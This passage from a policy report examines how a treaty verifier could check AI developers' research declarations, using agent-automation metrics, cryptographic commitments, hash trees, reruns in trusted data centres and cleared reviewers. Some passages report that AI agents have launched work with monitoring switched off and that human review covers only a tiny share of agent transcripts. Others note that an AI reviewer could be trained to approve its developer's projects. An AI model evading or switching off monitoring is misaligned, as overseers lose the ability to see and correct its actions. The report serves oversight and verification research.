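Yes-or-no questions would help more than a longer description. The form could include one on whether the work changes how a model trains, and another on whether the team has tried it on a general-purpose language model. Larkfield would have to answer yes to both, which would put the project in the right category but reveal slightly more than the vague sentence did. Naming the method would settle the classification only if the verifier had staff who could work out what the method might do in other applications.

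### Research done mostly by AI agents

Larkfield declares five researchers, but at a leading company the number of researchers would now be a poor measure of how much work gets done. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. The figure was 5.7 by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

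Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when agents complete most of it from a broad request, while people supervise and approve the result. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

At OpenAI's November ratio, five researchers would use 28.5 agent-workdays each day. They would still count as five people under a size limit like the one in the draft biological protocol. Adding the agents to the total would not fix the limit, because an hour of an agent's running time does not equal an hour of a researcher's work. For example, Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

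Agents can also produce far more than any team could read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them for 88 hours on one mathematical problem, and they generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. They argue that the ratio of people to agents no longer reflects how much of its research a company has handed over to agents.

The evidence does not show that AI agents run the laboratories. According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's research from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast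 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because AI helped its researchers. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The companies expect to go further, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In one of its scenarios, 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is speculation by a company that sells the technology, but even a much smaller change would make staff numbers a poor guide to which projects deserve attention.

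Office addresses are also less useful. Inspectors who visited Larkfield's office would find the people who set the agents' tasks, but the agents would be running in data centres, possibly in several countries. A company could move the agents much faster than it could update a form.

The agents also do their research by running finished models, so their computation would not appear under training compute. Scher and colleagues' draft allows chips to run existing models, and they consider training a new model much easier to detect than dangerous work by an old one. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence this way. The figures from 2026 make that assumption much less safe. Even a minimal entry would need a separate figure for the computation agents use.

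Pistillo and colleagues suggest more useful measures than headcounts. Companies would rate the agents' autonomy on a six-level scale for each type of task and report how much compute agents can use on experiments without human approval. Companies would also flag any line of research in which agents lead every task, because averages can hide such projects. A figure of 26% could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in about a quarter of the projects.

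*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other candidate metrics, including how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rival could learn from these figures how productive a company is, but hardly anything about its methods.

A verifier would still have to decide which figures should cause concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its own measurements would trigger limits, and that none of these measurements covers whether staff understand the research.

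Even the method entry would be unreliable if Larkfield's staff understood their own research poorly, because someone there has to know the method to name it. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the direction. Pistillo and colleagues also cite AI developers who admit that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A company in that position could file an incomplete description in good faith. The nuclear-style entry is less affected while people choose the aims, but a yearly description would quickly go out of date if agents began to choose them.

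Leaving each company to decide what to reveal would probably not work. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment to date, but the published version omits most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much compute went to safety was also dropped midway. An agreement would need to specify in advance what information of this kind companies must declare.

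### Which purposes a coarse entry can serve

How much detail is enough depends on what the verifier wants to do with it.

| Purpose | Entry that suffices | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Building confidence | Minimal | Regular entries from nearly all developers |
| Directing inspections | Nuclear-style, with closed questions | The right to ask questions and visit |
| Enforcing a compute limit | Minimal, with compute listed by data centre | Chip counts and checked registers of chip use |
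| Enforcing a research ban | None of the three | Access to code, records and people |

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. The minimal entry suits that first stage because governments lose little by filing it, and others can check whether their accounts stay consistent from year to year. It would be a poor guide for inspectors, who would always go to the largest training runs and never to Larkfield. Adding each project's purpose and answers to closed questions would give them better reasons to choose a small one.

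A compute limit requires the least information about research, but it becomes less effective as research continues. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in three years. Developers could then build the model that the limit was meant to prevent, even if every declaration were accurate.

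Under a research ban, developers would have no reason to declare a forbidden method, so the method entry would mostly reveal honest mistakes and borderline projects. To catch deliberate violations, the verifier would have to find work that was missing from the declarations or did not match them.

### When a permitted and a forbidden project look the same

Critics of coarse declarations could point out that a forbidden project can file the same entry as a permitted one. Two teams could both declare research on running language models more cheaply, with the same compute and number of staff, while one of them secretly develops a banned way to train models. The verifier could not tell from the entries which team it was. The declaration may even give the secret project cover, because an office full of researchers looks less suspicious when it has a declared purpose.

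The best reply is that the secret team has made a false statement, with a date and a name on it. Investigators would only have to show that the team trained models despite declaring that it did not, which is easier than proving that its method belonged to a banned category. The IAEA's experts likewise rejected Iran's 2003 account of its centrifuge research without knowing what Iran had left out.

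A declaration helps a verifier only if it is specific enough to be false. Almost any work would be consistent with "research on efficiency", but a team that answered no to "does this work change how a model trains?" would contradict itself if it did such work. A few well-chosen questions may therefore be more useful to a verifier than another paragraph of description.

It also requires evidence, which agents may help provide because they leave written records of their work. Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's reports on its monitoring that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. If an agreement made companies keep such records, investigators could compare them with an old declaration. But people at Anthropic review only about 50 of those transcripts a week, so a contradiction could go unnoticed for a long time. The records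 may also have gaps, since OpenAI's agents have launched work with monitoring switched off. Finally, the records would contain the methods that the declaration was supposed to protect.

The threat of exposure deters less when exposure may take years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year (an invented figure) that a former employee or an old record exposes a false entry. Over ten years the chance is about 40%, which might worry a company whose managers had signed the form. A government that expected a secret method to give it a decisive lead within two years would face a chance of just under 10% of being exposed before then.

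## Could a declaration be checked without reading the idea?

A verifier can check some facts about a research project without learning its method. But a person or a program has to read an unfamiliar idea to judge whether it is forbidden. A developer can fix the wording of a full description today and keep it hidden until someone has grounds to ask for it. Computers in a data centre that both sides trust could check large training runs and release only a verdict. For a project as small as Larkfield's, the verifier would probably still need people, and they would remember what they read.

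### Sealing the description

Larkfield could file its nuclear-style entry openly and seal the sentence about its method with a cryptographic commitment. This is a short code that the company would publish now, keeping the sentence hidden, so that it could later reveal the sentence and show that it is unchanged.

The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a "hash" of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern 256-bit function, finding a text that matches a given hash by brute force would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and finding any two texts that share a hash would take about 2¹²⁸, both far more than any computer could make.

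Larkfield would proceed as follows:

1. It writes a full description *m* of the method, including its experiments and settings.
2. It generates a long random number *r*.
3. It computes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and puts *c* in its declaration.
4. It stores *r* and *m* safely, since it can't open the commitment without both.
5. If the verifier has grounds for a challenge, Larkfield hands over *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*.

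The random number prevents a rival from testing guesses against the hash. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text, and Larkfield's method fits into 23 words. A rival could use a language model to generate plausible phrasings of many research directions, hash them all and look for a match. At a billion hashes a second, a trillion phrasings would take about 17 minutes. A match would reveal the method and confirm that Larkfield was working on it. If Larkfield adds a 256-bit random number to the text before hashing it, the rival has to guess that number too, which is infeasible.

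The verifier can supply a second random number for Larkfield to include. The commitment then can't be older than that number, so Larkfield can't pass off an old description as this year's.

### Opening one entry at a time

A hash tree lets a company with many projects answer a question about one without opening its descriptions of the others. Suppose Larkfield has four projects, A to D, and hashes each description together with a different random number. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results into a single top hash, publishing only that.

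To open project D, Larkfield reveals D's description and random number, the hash of C, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recalculates the top hash from these and checks that it matches. It learns nothing about what the other three projects are. The proof stays short as the tree grows. A company with 1,024 projects would need to supply only ten hashes, along with the project's description and random number, to open one of them.

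Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed such a tree for North Korea. American plans had asked the country to begin by declaring all its nuclear weapons, materials and sites. For North Korea, that would have meant giving the United States a list of targets before the talks had achieved anything. Under the proposal, North Korea would prepare the complete list at the start but hand over only the top hash, which fits on a piece of paper. It would then open the sites one by one as the talks advanced, and inspectors would check each against its description.

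Each description could also have layers. In Philippe and colleagues' example, the outer text for a storage site contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner text. The inner text lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and stays sealed until shortly before an inspection. Larkfield could put its answers to the verifier's closed questions in the outer layer and the method in the inner one.

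To help inspectors find undeclared sites, the proposal divides the map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. Every point would get a commitment, although only 100 to 200 would contain a site. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to show whether that point was on its list. Inspectors would have to visit the point if it wasn't listed, but the inspection could wait if it was.

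AI research has no such grid, so a verifier can't ask about an idea by its coordinates. It could organise the tree by building or team instead, and ask whether Larkfield had declared any project at 8 Canal Street. That would help less if AI agents running in a data centre abroad did the work. The form would also have to allow only one sealed description per project, or Larkfield could seal two contradictory ones and later open whichever suited it.

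The North Korean scheme is still a proposal, as are similar schemes. Glaser and Philippe had already suggested sealing lists of warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could use sealed declarations and public random numbers to choose the missile silos that it would show to be empty in satellite images.

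### What an opened commitment proves

When Larkfield opens a commitment, it proves that the text existed when it published the hash and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because the company could have sealed a careful description of a project it never ran. It also doesn't prove that the list of projects is complete. Harack and colleagues warn that a sealed declaration could simply be a lie if nobody ever opens any of it. They prefer that inspectors open parts at random or where they suspect cheating.

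Random opening works better for missile sites than for ideas. Suppose developers have sealed 200 descriptions, one of them false, and the verifier opens 20 at random each year. The verifier has a 10% chance each year of picking the false one, but at least 19 honest projects a year reveal their secrets to it. So random checks make more sense for the outer layer, and the verifier should need a specific reason to open a method.

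The verifier also needs something to compare the opened text with, such as code, records or a witness. But a sealed text stops the developer from adjusting its story. Iran changed its account of the P-2 centrifuge several times as inspectors learned more. If it had sealed a full account in October 2003, inspectors could have compared every later version with that text.

Opening a commitment discloses the idea to whoever reads it, even when the opening is justified, so a commitment mostly delays disclosure. That delay may be enough for many AI methods. DeepSeek needed only about four months to follow o1, so opening a description of OpenAI's method a year later would have harmed the company much less than opening it at once.

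A commitment that has to last for years also depends on the hash function staying secure. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A developer who could do the same could write an honest description of its research and a false, innocent one that share a hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does.

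In principle, a developer could keep the text sealed by using a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that hidden data meet a rule without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes this for tracking warheads. The method suits rules that can be stated as a calculation, such as a cap on the total compute in a set of sealed entries. A rule that a paragraph must not describe banned research is much harder to state that way. Harack and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations themselves impractical at scale because they take so much computing power.

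### Rerunning the work and releasing a verdict

A verifier can check the computation in a large training run as well as the description of it. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning random segments of a declared run to see whether they give approximately the results the developer reported. The rerun needs the developer's code and data, so it has to take place somewhere they won't leak.

Harack and colleagues propose a design in which the developer's chips or network equipment automatically produce commitments to the code and data during the work. The developer later sends the same code and data, encrypted, to a data centre, located in a neutral country, that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there check that the files match the commitments, then run the agreed tests and release the results. Each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the computers' memory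 if it feared a physical attack on the building.

The two sides need different assurances about this data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the chips, so that it can trust the results. The developer's side would control everything that leaves the building. It would block radio signals, limit how much data goes out and make sure that departing staff carry no storage devices.

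The verifier could rerun a random sample of the work in the operator's register. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips, 1.3% of their time was enough for a run at MIRI's upper limit. Suppose the operator disguises such a run as permitted jobs in its register. If the verifier reran 100 equal slices of chip time chosen at random, it would have a 73% chance of picking at least one from the disguised run. With 230 slices, the chance would be 95%. The operator could commit to the register in a hash tree beforehand and reveal only the entries the verifier picks.

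This calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry, but a developer might construct records that pass the check even though its chips never did the work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an unsolved research problem.

Parts of this system already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations, and none had to show its data to the others. Such experiments rely on hardware features like confidential computing, which keeps data hidden during a computation and lets outsiders check which program ran. It is available on recent Nvidia chips.

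Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The security record supports his caution. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant technologies of the chip makers Intel and AMD.

The stronger versions exist only as proposals. The table gives the development times their proponents expect.

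| Part of the system | State | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests on private data, using existing chips | Demonstrated | Ready to use at scale for less sensitive work, according to Harack |
| Monitoring devices added to existing data centres | Proposed | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues); under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
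| New security features inside AI chips | Proposed | Several years, including the time to replace older chips (Harack and colleagues) |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed | Construction could start at once, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution (Harack and colleagues) |
| Complete system that could withstand a major power | Proposed | A few years (Harack) |

These estimates assume a serious effort and come from people who want governments to build the system. Harack's 2025 report also predicted robust verification within a few years, so the estimated wait had not noticeably shortened by April 2026.

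### What a verdict gives away and what it misses

Even if each test releases only a yes or a no, several answers together can reveal the idea. Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a list of 64, so six verdicts could lead the rival in the earlier search example to the right one of its 40 directions. Harack and colleagues recognise this danger and would let the developer inspect each test and refuse it. But a developer who has read the test can write code to pass it, and one who refuses a reasonable test will look guilty.

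The verdict also covers only what someone programmed the test to check. A test can count operations or detect a method that the verifier already knows. Larkfield's trick is new, so no test would be designed to detect it.

Small projects would mostly escape reruns. Even if Larkfield used a fully monitored data centre, a project of 10²² FLOP would use only about 0.013% of the computation that 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days. The 230 random reruns that would almost certainly catch the large run would have about a 3% chance of including any part of Larkfield's project. A verifier could pick small jobs more often, but would still need a way to recognise which of them mattered.

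### Reviewers who can't forget

A cleared reviewer, someone both sides have vetted to see secret material, could read Larkfield's method and judge whether it would also make other companies' models cheaper to train. Interviewers and embedded auditors, like those in MIRI's draft, could find out about work that nobody had written down. Baker and colleagues expect these methods to be available soonest because they need no new hardware.

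Interviews work best when many people would have to keep the same secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Larkfield's project has five researchers, who could more easily agree on a false story. Harack and colleagues point out that a developer could also keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the interviewers.

The other difficulty is that a reviewer cannot unlearn an idea. A company can recover a document and wipe a computer, but the reviewer will still know that skipping calculations on easy words works. If they later join a rival that is still searching for a method that works, they could steer their new colleagues toward this one without mentioning Larkfield. They might do so unintentionally, since it's hard to recommend an experiment you know will fail.

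Larkfield would struggle to prove what had happened. The rival could say it had found the trick independently, which might be true. Larkfield's commitment would show that it had the idea before the reviewer arrived, but not where the rival got it.

Microsoft and Huawei both let government experts examine their secret source code on tightly controlled premises, which Harack and colleagues cite as a precedent. It is a weaker precedent for algorithmic insights, because an inspector who could never memorize a large program could easily remember an insight stated in 23 words.

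Several rules could limit the harm. Interviewers could stick to a narrow list of questions agreed in advance, much as managed access limits what nuclear inspectors see. Harack and colleagues suggest that reviewers work inside the neutral data centre, see only what the developer has agreed to show, and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. Reviewers could even signal the answer with a flag visible from far outside. This controls what they report during the job, but not what they remember afterwards.

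To address this, the same proposal would ban reviewers from working for any government or major AI company for a set number of years. Reviewers could read the most sensitive material early in their term and spend the rest of it on less sensitive work, so part of the waiting time would be useful. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

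How long a ban should last depends on how long the idea would have stayed secret anyway. Two years would have been plenty for o1 but far too short for the staged design of the hydrogen bomb, which France was still trying to confirm after 16 years. A long ban would make it hard to recruit reviewers, because the people best able to judge a new training method are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

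A verifier could assign each reviewer to only one company, so that nobody could combine the secrets of several. But then no reviewer would notice if two companies gave different accounts of the same joint project.

An AI reviewer might avoid the problem of memory, because it could be deleted after reading the description and giving its verdict. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex properties without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Establishing that trust is the hard part, because whoever trained the reviewer could have trained it to approve their own projects, and a developer could word its description to fool it. If those problems were solved, the verifier could get an expert judgement on a small project without anyone new learning the idea.

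### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What it reveals | What it establishes | Does it cover research that uses little compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | Nothing about the hidden text until someone opens it, then everything in the opened part | The text existed by a certain date and is unchanged | Yes, if the developer declares the project |
| Rerun in a trusted data centre | One answer per test, though many answers can identify a method | The sampled work ran as declared and passed the tests | Hardly at all |
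| Reviewers, auditors and interviews | Possibly the whole idea, to people who will remember it | An informed but fallible judgement about whether the entry is true and the work allowed | Yes, if the verifier knows whom to ask |

A verifier can use commitments and reruns routinely and save the reviewer for disputes. Suppose Larkfield files its nuclear-style entry with a sealed description and answers "no" when asked whether the work changes how a model trains. An employee then tells the verifier the answer is false. The verifier asks Larkfield to open that one description, and a reviewer under a job ban compares it with the project's code. If Larkfield also sealed the code at the time, it can't swap in a harmless version. The reviewer reports only whether the answer was true, and every other company's method stays sealed.

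That sequence starts with a declared entry and an informant. If Larkfield had never declared the project, the verifier would have no text to open and probably no job to rerun, so it would depend entirely on the employee.
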